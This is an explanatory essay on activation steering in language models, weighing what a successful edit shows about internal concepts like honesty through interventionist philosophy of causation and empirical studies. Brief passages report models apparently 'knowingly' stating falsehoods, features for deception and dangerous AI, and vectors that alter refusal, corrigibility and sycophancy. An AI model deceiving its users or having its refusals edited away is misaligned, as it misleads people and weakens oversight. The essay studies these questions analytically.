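# What successful steering does and does not show about a language model's internal concepts

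## What is steering, and what do people conclude from it?

Activation steering techniques change what a language model writes by editing the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its trained weights or the prompt. For example, an engineer can compute a list of numbers associated with truthful text and add it to the model's internal state at each step, which often makes the answers more truthful. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used such a method to raise the truthfulness score of a small model called Alpaca from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of misconceptions.

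When an edit works, researchers often go beyond reporting the score and conclude that the model has an internal concept of truth or honesty. Some also conclude that the model values honesty, or that it was lying before the edit. Whether a successful edit can support these conclusions depends first on what the edit does to the model.

### Activations, layers and directions

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first turns each token into a list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer does some arithmetic on the list and adds the result back to it. A layer's attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and the rest of the layer works on each token's list separately. The running list is called the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí,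 2026) compares it to a shared memory, because layers add to it and do not overwrite it. An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at a given layer and token position. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a score for every possible next token.

Each activation in GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019, consists of 1,600 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions, much as two numbers fix a point on a map. A direction in that space is like north-east on the map, in that moving along it changes several coordinates at once, in fixed proportions. The dot product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, gives how far an activation lies along a given direction.

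Most steering research assumes that models encode at least some properties of text as directions, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. Sentiment is the best-studied case. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues used five methods to look for a positive–negative direction in the small model GPT-2. On a scale where 100% means the same direction, the five directions were between 73% and 99% similar to one another, and at most 2.4% similar to a random direction. A single direction may still not capture a whole property. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for further structure that depends on how a sentiment word is used, and Li and colleagues found a second direction, at right angles to their first, that also separated true answers from false ones better than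 chance. Researchers call several such directions taken together a subspace.

Researchers often find such directions with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property off an activation. The best probe that Li and colleagues trained told true answers from false ones 83.3% of the time. Sawant and Krejčí compare probes to thermometers inserted into the network, and add that finding information in an activation does not explain how the model uses it. Steering appeals to researchers partly because it does more than detect information.

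### The standard recipe

The recipe starts from a contrast set: paired or grouped texts that differ, as far as the researcher can arrange it, only in the property of interest. The researcher runs the model on all of them, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (average activation on texts with the property) − (average activation on texts without it)

The result v is the steering vector. When the model later runs on a new prompt, the researcher replaces the activation h at that layer with

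h′ = h + αv

and lets the remaining layers carry on from there. The number α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the other way.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. The activations average (4, 3) for honest answers and (4, 1) for dishonest answers, so the difference is v = (0, 2). On a new question, the model's activation is h = (5, 1). Steering with α = 1.5 adds αv = (0, 3), so the later layers receive (5, 4).

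In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built their contrast sets from multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang. The two texts in a pair contain the same question and differ only in the final letter, A or B. One letter selects the answer that shows the behaviour, and the other selects its opposite. They recorded activations at that letter, averaged the differences over many pairs, and added the resulting vector at every position after the user's prompt. They tried every layer and kept the one with the largest effect, around layer 13 in the smaller of their two models. They also set the strength by trial, since large multipliers made the text worse.

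In another version, Li and colleagues edited selected attention heads rather than the whole residual stream, and measured α in standard deviations of each head's activations along the direction. Some researchers take v from a probe's weights, or from the direction along which paired activations differ most, instead of from a difference of averages.

### Other ways to edit an activation

Three other edits appear in the same literature, and researchers use each to answer a somewhat different question. They compare with steering as follows, where u is v scaled to length one.

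| Edit | New activation | Result for h = (5, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | h + αv | (5, 4), with α = 1.5 |
| Clamping a feature to the value c | h + (c − f)d | (5, 10), with f = 1, c = 10, d = (0, 1) |
| Removing a direction | h − (h·u)u | (5, 0) |
| Interchange along a direction | h + (s·u − h·u)u | (5, 3), with s = (2, 3) from another input |

Clamping uses a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations by adding up a few directions from a very large set. Each direction in the set is a feature. In the table, d is a feature's direction and f is how active the feature is on the current token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and fewer than 300 were active on an average token. To clamp a feature, they fixed its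 activity at a chosen value c, rebuilt the activation, and added back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. Clamping shifts each activation by the amount needed to bring the feature to c, whereas steering shifts every activation by the same amount. When the feature was inactive to begin with (f = 0), clamping is equivalent to adding a fixed vector.

Removing a direction u, also called directional ablation, makes the activation's component along u the same for every input, so later layers can't use that component to distinguish inputs. Researchers usually do this to test whether the model needs the direction for a task.

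An interchange intervention takes its new value from the model itself. The researcher runs the model on one input, the source, and stores all or part of an activation, then runs the model on another input, the base, with the stored value substituted in. In the definition used by *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), the result is the model's output for the base with the chosen variables set to their values on the source. The stored value can be a whole activation, the output of one attention head, or (as in the table) only the position along one direction. The researcher does not choose a strength, because the source input fixes it. According to *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), one reason to prefer interchange interventions for neural networks is that they set variables only to values that actually arise in the model.

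*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers remove or swap activations sometimes to find out what causes a behaviour and sometimes just to change it, and that the computation is the same in both cases.

### How a control method became a check on labels

Steering began as an engineering technique. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) trace the idea to image generators of the mid-2010s, in which shifting an internal vector in one direction produced smiles. By 2022 researchers could steer text models too, but they had to run a separate optimisation for each vector. Turner and colleagues' method, activation addition, needed only the difference between the activations for two prompts. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result while the model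 continued "I hate you because", and the model produced a declaration of love. A vector built from the word "weddings" raised the share of GPT-2-XL's completions with wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90% at the best layer. Contrastive activation addition, the version by Panickssery and colleagues described above, followed in December 2023 and replaced the single pair of prompts with a large contrast set to reduce noise.

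In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) used steering for a second purpose, to test methods for reading concepts such as honesty off a model's activations. They recognised that a successful reading shows only a correlation, so they proposed following it with manipulation (pushing the activity up or down), termination (removing it to see what fails) and recovery (restoring it to see what returns). They argued that a reading method that also gives effective control deserves more trust, because the evidence is causal.

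Sparse autoencoders made the need for a check more pressing because they produce millions of unlabelled features. A person or another model labels a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. Templeton and colleagues observed that a feature could respond reliably to something without having any function in the model. Before accepting a label, they wanted evidence that the concept was present when the feature was active and that changing the feature changed behaviour to match. When they clamped a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" to ten times its highest normal value, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. They also tested a feature that was active on programming mistakes. Increasing it made the model invent an error message for correct code, and decreasing it made the model predict the output that faulty code would have given without the fault. Templeton and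 colleagues called such results "compelling evidence" that their labels matched how the model used the features.

Five months later, Anthropic's quantitative follow-up, *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), described those first experiments as a way to verify interpretations. It reported mixed results for 29 features related to social bias and politics. Steering with many of them changed the expected scores. But the researchers had picked the features by the contexts in which they were active, and they saw no inherent reason why a feature's effects should match those contexts. For instance, steering with a feature labelled as an anti-abortion stance changed answers about immigration more than steering with a feature about immigration did.

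### Four claims from one success

A researcher might make an "honesty" vector by subtracting a model's average activations under an instruction to lie from its average activations under an instruction to be honest. Adding the vector to the model's activations might then raise its share of true answers on a benchmark from 40% to 60%. People draw at least four conclusions from results like this, and often move from one to the next within a sentence.

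The most modest conclusion, the control claim, is that editing the activation in this way makes this model's answers more truthful. This describes the edited model, not how the unedited one works. It still generalises from the questions tested to others like them, and each behaviour needs its own evidence. In the larger model that Panickssery and colleagues tested, a vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83, but their vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) lowered it slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60.

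When nobody is editing the model, its activations fall further along the honesty direction for some ordinary questions than for others. The mediation claim is that these natural differences help produce the differences in how truthful the answers are. Successful steering leaves this open, because it shows only that an edit can change the answers. Tigges and colleagues made a similar claim about sentiment and supported it with several kinds of edit. Removing the sentiment direction reduced the model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews by 76%. Swapping the position along that direction between pairs of real reviews, in a single layer, reversed the verdict in up to 53.5% of cases, against 0.6% for a random direction. They also tried activation addition, but they were wary of pushing activations outside their normal range and based their confidence partly on the swaps. Philosophers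 have a separate literature on what an edit must be like to show that something is a cause.

The representation claim adds that the direction stands for honesty in the model's processing, and not for something that tends to accompany honesty, such as caution. A model can score well for truthfulness on TruthfulQA by replying "I have no comment", which is why Li and colleagues also scored answers for informativeness. If the vector carried a reluctance to commit, the control claim and the mediation claim could both be true while the label "honesty" was wrong. Philosophers disagree about what it takes for an internal state to stand for anything, but steering researchers readily make this claim. Panickssery and colleagues move from accurate steering to "how high-level concepts are represented" in one sentence of their abstract. Li and colleagues suggest, more tentatively, that models may represent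 how likely a statement is to be true even while they write falsehoods.

The attitude claim is about the model as a whole rather than a direction, for example that the model values honesty, believes what it writes, or intended to deceive before the edit. Zou and colleagues distinguished a truthful model, which avoids stating falsehoods, from an honest one, which states what it believes and so can still be wrong. Calling a model honest therefore credits it with beliefs, which they were willing to do. In a 70-billion-parameter model, a direction read from the activations picked the right TruthfulQA answer 69.8% of the time, while the model's own preferred answer was right only 29.9% of the time. They attributed low scores largely to cases in which the model "knowingly" departs from its internal concept of truth, and called those cases dishonest. They based this argument on reading activations,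 but it is easy to make the same argument from a steering result, by taking the improvement after the edit as a sign of what the model had been holding back.

A correctly labelled concept is also not enough to establish the attitude claim. A model needs some representation of lying to summarise a detective novel, whether or not it lies itself. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception and for dangerous AI in Claude 3 Sonnet, but they distinguished knowing about lies from being capable of lying, and both from actually lying. They suggested that a feature for harmful AI might be active because the model is explaining that its training made it harmless.

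## When does changing something show that it is a cause?

The control claim is about what an edit causes, and the mediation claim is about what the model's own activations cause when nobody edits them. Interventionism, a philosophical theory of causation, helps in judging both claims because it defines causes in terms of experiments. Roughly, X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y.

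Most of the difficulty lies in saying what counts as the right way to change something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses a barometer as an example. Low air pressure makes a barometer fall and also brings storms, so a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. Moving the needle by hand should make no difference to the weather. But if an experimenter checks the air pressure first and moves the needle to match, low readings and storms will still go together. In a drug trial, if patients recover because they expect a pill to help, giving them the drug raises the recovery rate even though the drug itself does nothing.

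### Woodward's definition

The philosopher James Woodward set out the most detailed version of the theory in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. A variable is anything that can take different values, such as air pressure or whether a patient recovers. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some possible intervention on X would change Y (or the probabilities of its values) while every other variable in the set stays fixed at some value.

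The other variables are held fixed because X may affect Y by two routes that cancel out, and changing X without holding the others fixed would then seem to do nothing. The phrase "at some value" allows for causes that matter only in some circumstances. Eberhardt's *Direct Cause* gives the example of a car with a dead battery, which won't start however much fuel is in the tank. Fuel is still a cause of starting, because it makes a difference when the battery is charged. Similarly, an edit that changes a model's answers to only some questions can still show that the edited activation is a cause. The word "possible" includes interventions that nobody can carry out. No one can alter the moon's gravity, but we can work out from physics how the tides would change if someone did.

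To intervene on X, an experimenter needs something that controls it, which Woodward calls an intervention variable, or I. In a drug trial, I might be a coin toss that decides who gets the drug. Baumgartner and Drouet, in *Identifying intervention variables*, quote Woodward's four conditions on I, which in plainer words are:

1. I causes X.
2. At some values of I, X depends only on I and no longer on its other causes.
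3. Every causal route from I to Y goes through X.
4. I is statistically independent of any other cause of Y that acts by a route avoiding X.

The pill that works through patients' expectations violates the third condition, and the experimenter who checks the air pressure before moving the needle violates the fourth.

### A toy network

A network small enough to work out by hand makes the conditions easier to apply. Suppose that its state at one layer consists of four numbers, (h1, h2, h3, h4), from which the later layers compute a score for giving a false answer:

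y = 2h1 + h2 + 3·max(0, h3 − 1)

The higher y is, the more likely the network is to answer falsely. The number h1 signals falsehood, and h2 measures how formal the tone is. On every real input, h3 is 0. The expression max(0, h3 − 1) is the larger of 0 and h3 − 1, so the last term adds nothing until h3 exceeds 1. No later layer uses h4, so changing it does not affect y.

Suppose a researcher steers this network by adding (1.5, 0, 0, 0) to its state. This changes only h1, and it raises y by 2 × 1.5 = 3 on every input.

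### Adding a vector is a soft intervention

Woodward's second condition requires the experimenter to override whatever normally determines X. Steering doesn't do that, because the input still affects the activation after the researcher has added the vector. The scores for two inputs to the toy network show the difference between adding to h1 and setting it:

| | Score for input A, (0, 1, 0, 2) | Score for input B, (1, 1, 0, 5) |
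|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1 | 3 |
| Add 1.5 to h1 | 4 | 6 |
| Set h1 to 1.5 | 4 | 4 |

Eberhardt makes the same distinction with experiments on income. Fixing each participant's income regardless of education is a hard, or "surgical", intervention. Giving everyone an extra $5,000 is a soft intervention, because education still affects how much each person has. Steering is like the extra $5,000. Removing a direction, or swapping in a value along it from another input, is a hard intervention on the activation's position along that direction.

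The terms vary a little between fields. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses "soft intervention" for replacing the rule that computes a variable with another rule. Its broader term, "interventional", also covers edits that build the new rule from the old one, as adding a vector does. Such edits can accumulate. Adding 1.5 to h1 twice adds 3, while setting h1 to 1.5 twice is the same as setting it once.

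Steering can show causation without meeting the second condition. Baumgartner and Drouet call this condition the least significant of the four, and report that researchers can still work out a good deal of causal structure from soft interventions. Woodward's 2003 definition permits only surgical interventions, but Eberhardt built two causal models that could be distinguished by a well-chosen soft intervention but not by any surgical intervention on the observed variables.

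Soft interventions make the results harder to interpret. Adding the same vector produces different final states for different inputs, and *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that the vector's effect on the output depends on the state it is added to. In the toy network, the clean edit always raises y by 3, but only because y increases linearly with h1. In a real network, the effect of a given strength varies from prompt to prompt, and a benchmark score averages over that variation.

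Steering also leaves the model's natural variation in place, which limits what it can show about the mediation claim. Without an edit, input B scores 2 more than input A. Setting h1 to the same value for both inputs removes the gap, which shows that h1 was responsible for all of it. Steering by adding 1.5 to h1 for both inputs leaves the gap at 2, as it would if the gap came from elsewhere in the network.

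### Why the control claim is secure

In an ordinary steering experiment, let X be the raw activation at the edited layer, Y the model's answer, and I the researcher's decision whether to add the vector. Adding a nonzero vector always changes the activation, so I causes X.

The edit also reaches the answer only through the activation. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a short piece of code that catches a layer's output, adds the vector and passes the result on. The later layers then process it as they would any other activation. The paper's experiments edited three layers at once, at every token position. X then has to include all the edited activations, because the edit at the last of the three layers reaches the answer without passing through the first.

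The researcher can also easily make the intervention independent of other causes of the answer. They choose the vector and strength in advance, apply them to every prompt, and compare the answers with those of the unedited model on the same prompts. Choosing a different strength for each prompt after seeing how the model tends to answer it would break this independence, just as checking the air pressure before moving the needle would.

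In most sciences it is hard to know whether a manipulation meets these conditions. Baumgartner and Drouet argue that Woodward's definitions alone cannot settle this. To show that the manipulation I causes X, an experimenter would need a second intervention on I, then a third on the second, and so on without end, so some causal knowledge has to come from elsewhere. For a neural network, much of it comes from the program, because engineers specified which calculation feeds into which. They therefore know where an edit enters and which later calculations it can affect.

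Steering can change its target more precisely than most experiments on brains can. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare edits to networks with drugs, brain stimulation and the use of light to activate modified neurons. A drug may act on several kinds of cell, and researchers have to find out which. In a network, however, researchers can manipulate individual variables "with perfect precision and accuracy", according to Geiger and colleagues.

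Steering is a soft intervention, but it otherwise meets Woodward's conditions about as well as any experiment in science when X is the raw activation. If the answers change, the edited activation is a cause of them. This establishes the control claim for the model and the kind of prompts tested, which is more than a probe can do.

### What changes when X is a concept

The same experiment is harder to interpret if X is the model's concept of honesty instead of the raw activation. Whether the conditions are met then depends on facts that nobody can learn by reading the program. Adding the vector certainly changes the activation, but it changes the concept of honesty only if that concept lies along the vector, which is part of what the experiment was supposed to show. The edit may also change the answers through something other than honesty. For example, a vector that also made the text more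 formal would be what philosophers call a fat-handed intervention, one that changes other causes of the outcome along with its target.

Baumgartner and Drouet describe a medical experiment with the same weakness. To find out whether depression causes insomnia, doctors might give patients an antidepressant and see whether they sleep better. If the patients do, the doctors have learned that the drug improves their sleep. They have learned something about depression only if the drug doesn't also make people drowsy, which takes a separate study to check. "This drug improves sleep" corresponds to the control claim about a vector, and "depression causes insomnia" to a claim about a concept.

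The toy network avoids this problem because we know its design. The clean edit changes only h1, which is defined as the falsehood signal, so it intervenes on both the raw state and the falsehood signal. A researcher who saw only that y had risen by 3 could not conclude this without knowing what else the edit had changed and whether the later layers used those changes.

To intervene on a concept such as honesty, a researcher has to decide which changes to a model's activations count as changes in honesty. That requires a mapping between activations and concepts, and it may be that nobody can specify one. According to Baumgartner, in *The Logical Form of Interventionism*, Woodward's 2003 definition makes "X causes Y" false when no intervention on X is possible. By 2008 Woodward preferred to treat the claim as ill-defined. The later view suits steering better. If a researcher can't say what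 changing the model's honesty would involve, the claim that honesty affects its answers isn't yet precise enough to test, but it hasn't been shown to be false.

### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl offers another way to compare a claim with its evidence. Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and evidence at one level doesn't by itself answer questions at the next. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the levels to interpretability research, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example:

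| Level | Question about refusal | What an answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go along with refusing? | Researchers can read refusal off this layer |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Editing here changes refusal under the conditions tested |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, which change would have made it refuse? | This edit would have produced a refusal in this case |

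Steering belongs at the second level. In Joshi and colleagues' case study, a steering vector reliably makes a model more polite or more likely to refuse, and researchers conclude that the model "represents" honesty or has a refusal variable. The experiment shows that the probabilities of different outputs vary with the steering strength α. The conclusion also requires the vector to correspond to a variable inside the model that helps produce its behaviour for that specific concept. Joshi and colleagues point out that the vector might mix several concepts, that other vectors might work equally well, or that the edit might exploit a shortcut the model doesn't normally use. They call the vector itself a "control handle", and would want to see it keep working on new kinds of text, affect a limited part of the activation space, and combine in the expected way with the model's other computations.

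Joshi and colleagues classified 186 claims from 50 papers by the level of the evidence and the level of the wording. In about half the cases, readers could take the wording to claim more than the evidence supported. The count depends on how one reads ordinary verbs such as "encodes", which Joshi and colleagues treat as a word that can carry a counterfactual meaning, though they acknowledge that many researchers may use it loosely. They call the survey a pilot and attribute the mismatches to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable experiments.

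The counterfactual level is in one respect easier to reach with networks than in medicine. A doctor can't treat a patient and also find out how the same patient would have done without treatment, but a researcher can run the same prompt with the same random choices, with and without editing an activation, and compare the outputs. This comparison shows the effect of editing the activation. To learn what the model would have written if it had been more honest, the researcher also has to know which edit makes the model more honest without changing anything else.

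Joshi and colleagues attribute to Nanda and colleagues the view that interpretability researchers should pick practical test tasks and judge methods by their success on them. Anyone who only wants more truthful answers to a known set of questions can reasonably take this view, because they need only the control claim. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative about other situations only if it rules out explanations under which the method would pass the test but fail elsewhere. Knowing what a vector does is therefore most useful in practice when researchers can't test in advance, for example when they want to rely on an honesty vector in situations that are new to the model.

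### Why swapping is stronger evidence than steering

Interchange interventions, which take their new values from a run on another real input, provide some of the missing evidence. If swapping in a value from another input reliably changes the answer to match that input, then a researcher can control the answer by choosing which input to take the value from. But being able to control the answer does not imply that an interchange would succeed, because the control may rely on values that no input ever produces.

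In the toy network, adding 2 to h3 raises y by 3, just as the clean edit does. But h3 is 0 on every real input, so an interchange intervention on h3 replaces 0 with 0 and changes nothing. Both methods work on h1. Replacing input A's h1 with input B's raises A's score from 1 to 3, which is B's score.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, measured this asymmetry in two open models, Qwen and Llama. The task for Llama was to translate English words into Spanish, and the task for Qwen was to put verbs into the past tense. Each prompt contained ten worked examples. In a second version of each prompt, the researchers shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the task was no longer clear. They then tried to restore the right answer by editing the activation at the last token of the shuffled prompt. As a reference, they replaced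 this activation with the one from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and at every later layer, which produced the right answer on all 64 prompts for each model. They scored other edits by how far each shifted the model towards the right answer, as a percentage of the shift in the reference case:

| Edit at the chosen layer only | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Swap in the activation from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
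| Add the steering vector at its usual strength | 54.4% | 82.4% |
| Add the steering vector, scaled to the size of the natural difference | 0.7% | 1.7% |

At its usual strength, the vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural difference between the two prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. So the researchers had control at that layer, but not by recreating the activation that the model reaches when it does the task. They tested one task and one layer per model, which they chose because steering worked well there. The failed swap does not rule out a natural state for the task, which Shih and colleagues note could be spread over several activations or form only in later layers.

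They also found a case in which the model did use what an edit changed. They trained models with 7 billion parameters to follow a series of moves and write down the resulting state after each one. Each state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. The researchers changed the internal representation of that bit without changing the written text. If the model computed from this representation, it should apply the next move to the altered state. It did so in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the model's prediction changed to match, so the edit had not simply pushed the model towards a particular answer.

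Shih and colleagues made this edit by adding the difference between two average activations, restricted to a small subspace, which is close to the standard steering recipe. A vector built this way can therefore change a state that the model uses in its computation. They knew the rule for updating the state, so they could predict what the model should write after each possible next move and show that the vector had changed the state. Nobody has an equally exact rule for honesty.

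## Does a steering vector change only the concept it is named after?

An honesty vector that also makes the text more formal is a "fat-handed" intervention, meaning that it changes more than its intended target. If the formality helps raise a truthfulness score, honesty explains at most part of the improvement.

Krickel's *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance* quotes Woodward's 2008 definition of a fat-handed intervention. An intervention on X is fat-handed if it also changes variables that affect the outcome and are not on the route from the intervention through X to the outcome. In the toy network from the previous section, adding (1, 0, 0, 1) changes h4 as well as the falsehood signal h1, but it is not fat-handed because h4 has no effect on the score y. Adding (1, 1, 0, 0) is fat-handed because it also changes the tone h2, which raises y without going through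 h1. Changes caused by the target itself don't make an intervention fat-handed, so steering a model toward honesty is not fat-handed if the model flatters its users less only because it has become more honest.

### Eronen's argument about psychology

Psychologists face the same problem when they try to change one mental state to see what it causes. Eronen (2018) argued in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions* that these interventions are typically both fat-handed and soft. A researcher testing whether negative thoughts cause anxiety can't change those thoughts directly, and a conversation or exercise meant to reduce them may also change the person's mood or expectations. Psychologists who took up the argument point to cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, which often combines limits on time in bed with attempts to change how patients think, so better sleep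 after treatment doesn't show which part helped.

Eronen added that it is hard to check how fat-handed such an intervention is. A researcher would have to measure the other mental states it might have changed, and Eronen argued in the 2020 journal version that psychological measurement is too uncertain for this. Many psychologists don't try. Chester and Lasko reviewed manipulations in their field and found that most had either no validation at all or only a check on measures that should change with the target. A steering experiment that scores only the target behaviour also doesn't test whether the vector changed other concepts.

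### Changing a concept and changing what it is made of

An edit can also change more than its target because the target is made of smaller things. A model can't become more honest inside unless the numbers that make up its activations change, just as a person's mood presumably can't change unless the brain does. Philosophers say that mood supervenes on brain state, meaning that two people, or one person at two times, can't differ in mood without differing in brain state.

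In 2009 Baumgartner argued that supervenience creates a problem for Woodward's original definitions. As Baetu explains in *How interventionist accounts of causation work in experimental practice*, an experimenter who wants to show that a mood causes behaviour has to change the mood while holding other causes of the behaviour fixed. One of those causes is the brain state, which nobody can hold fixed while changing the mood. Every intervention on a mental state would then be fat-handed, meaning that it also changes another cause of the behaviour, and no experiment could show that mental states cause anything. The same argument would rule out any experiment on a concept in a language model, however good the steering vector.

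Woodward replied in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, which circulated in 2011 and appeared in a journal in 2015. In his example, total cholesterol is the sum of one type that raises the risk of heart disease and another that lowers it, so nobody can change the harmful type while holding both the total and the protective type fixed. It would be absurd to conclude from this that the harmful type does not raise the risk. Woodward therefore proposed that experimenters should not have to hold fixed anything that the target depends on by definition or by supervenience. He made the same point in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (2022), arguing that an intervention on a higher-level variable also changes its lower-level basis, and that this basis is not a confounder.

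Romero, in *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015), uses the same fact differently. When a mouse finds its way through a maze, its hippocampus, a part of the brain, builds a map of the surroundings. Romero argues that experimenters can't intervene on the navigation without also changing at least one of the mechanism's components, and that any intervention on a component also changes the navigation. Romero takes this unavoidable fat-handedness as a sign that the components make up the navigation rather than cause it. Krickel rejects fat-handedness as a definition of that relation, but agrees that the relation is not causal.

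Baetu objects that Woodward's exemption assumes what experimenters would have to show. In a 1997 experiment by Rainville and colleagues, hypnotic suggestion changed how unpleasant people found painful heat without changing how intense it felt, and activity in one brain region changed too. The suggestion may have changed the unpleasantness, or it may have changed the brain activity that produced the ratings. The experiment gives no evidence that the feeling supervenes on the brain activity, and declaring that it does wouldn't show which of these happened.

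Steering researchers don't need to settle most of this dispute. If certain numbers in an activation make up the model's honesty, then changing its honesty means changing those numbers, and an objection to that would apply equally to every experiment on a mind. Tone is not part of what makes up honesty, so on both Woodward's view and Baetu's, a change in tone that affects the answers is a rival explanation. Baetu's objection still leaves a practical problem, because Woodward's exemption covers only the numbers that make up honesty, and a researcher who doesn't know which numbers those are can't tell an exempt change from a confounding one.

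### How other properties enter through the contrast set

In the standard recipe, separate causes usually enter the vector through subtraction. Suppose a researcher collects false and true statements to find the toy network's falsehood direction, but the false ones come from official-sounding hoaxes and the true ones from casual chat. The activations average (1, 1, 0, 3) for the false statements and (0, 0, 0, 3) for the true ones, so subtracting gives the steering vector v = (1, 1, 0, 0). Adding v raises y by 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, as the clean edit in the previous section did, but one third of this increase comes through tone.

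The researcher can fix this by making half of each group formal. Tone then averages 0.5 in both groups and cancels, which leaves v = (1, 0, 0, 0). But researchers can balance only the properties they think of. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which builds contrast sets automatically, lists length, sentence structure, shared words, answer format and task framing as common differences between the two groups. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) adds topic and writing style, and warns that imbalances can remain even after deliberate balancing.

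Unintended changes from steering are easier to see in images than in text, where a slight change of tone is easy to miss. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes an "age" vector built from prompts that paired a young woman with an old man. Steering with it changed the person's gender along with their age.

Some methods of building a steering vector have no natural opposite to subtract. For a single word, researchers often take the model's activation when asked about that word and subtract the average over a list of other words. Using a different list shifts the vectors for all words outside both lists by the same amount, the difference between the two averages. If all these vectors share a steering effect, that effect may come from the list. A researcher can test for this by rebuilding the vector with a second list that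 shares no words with the first. Long, varied lists should give similar averages, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove a bias that all such lists share.

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) reports a case in which the unwanted property explained the whole effect. A small Llama model had to decide whether one statement follows from another ("entailment") or conflicts with it ("contradiction"). It answered "entailment" every time, so it missed all 4,957 contradictions in the test. It correctly accepted that "Bob is a friend of Alice" follows from "Alice is a friend of Bob", but it also accepted that Alice is married to herself.

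Yuan and Vlachos built what looked like a vector for sound reasoning from the difference between a model's activations on questions it got right and on those it got wrong. But the model always gave the same answer, so splitting the questions this way also sorted them by their correct answer. Accuracy on the contradictions rose to 100% when the vector was applied only to them. When it was applied to 500 entailment questions, the model answered "contradiction" to 298 of them, and accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%.

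Two further tests suggested that steering changed the choice of answer word rather than the reasoning. In the first, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. Steering only during the reasoning corrected none of the contradictions, while steering only at the final answer corrected all of them. In the second, adding a fixed bonus to the answer word's score gave the same accuracy as steering on three other reasoning benchmarks. Random vectors of the same length had no effect. The results at other strengths are less clear. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength corrected the contradictions without spoiling the other answers, yet they also list 100% accuracy at three lower strengths. Even if one of those strengths worked well, the first test would still be evidence that steering did not repair the reasoning.

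Here the edit seems to have changed the answer without changing the reasoning at all. This failure goes further than that of the mixed vector in the toy network, which did change the falsehood signal. Other steering results may be partly due to the same problem. According to *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that spurious biases contribute substantially to steering's effect on individual inputs.

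### How large the side effects are

The most systematic measurements come from *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers listed 67 behaviours, such as conciseness, initiative and admitting uncertainty, and built a difference-of-averages vector for each in three open models. About 50 vectors per model reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. The researchers applied each of these at five strengths to 96 prompts, and another language model scored every answer for all 67 behaviours from 1 to 4.

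Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of a steering vector and another behaviour showed a significant side effect, or 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. In the smallest model, steering for initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering for detecting harmful intent changed only 9. The scores depend on the judging model. A second model's scores closely matched the first's, but human raters reproduced the first model's ordering on only four of the fifteen behaviours checked.

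About 64% of the variation in these effects followed a single pattern, in which vectors that increased explanation and initiative reduced conciseness, and vice versa. Many vectors with different names therefore also pushed the model towards saying more or saying less. Answer length alone accounted for at most 19% of the effects. In unsteered text, the strongest pattern among the same behaviours explained only 9% to 10% of the variation, so steering itself linked these behaviours. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) proposes that such spillovers occur because behaviours share a few directions inside the model, so an edit aimed at one also changes others.

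Steering one model to be more thorough made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it to admit uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of traits where steering for each significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The angle between two vectors is the same in both directions, so researchers can't check a vector for unwanted effects just by measuring its angle to other vectors. The best angle-based measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

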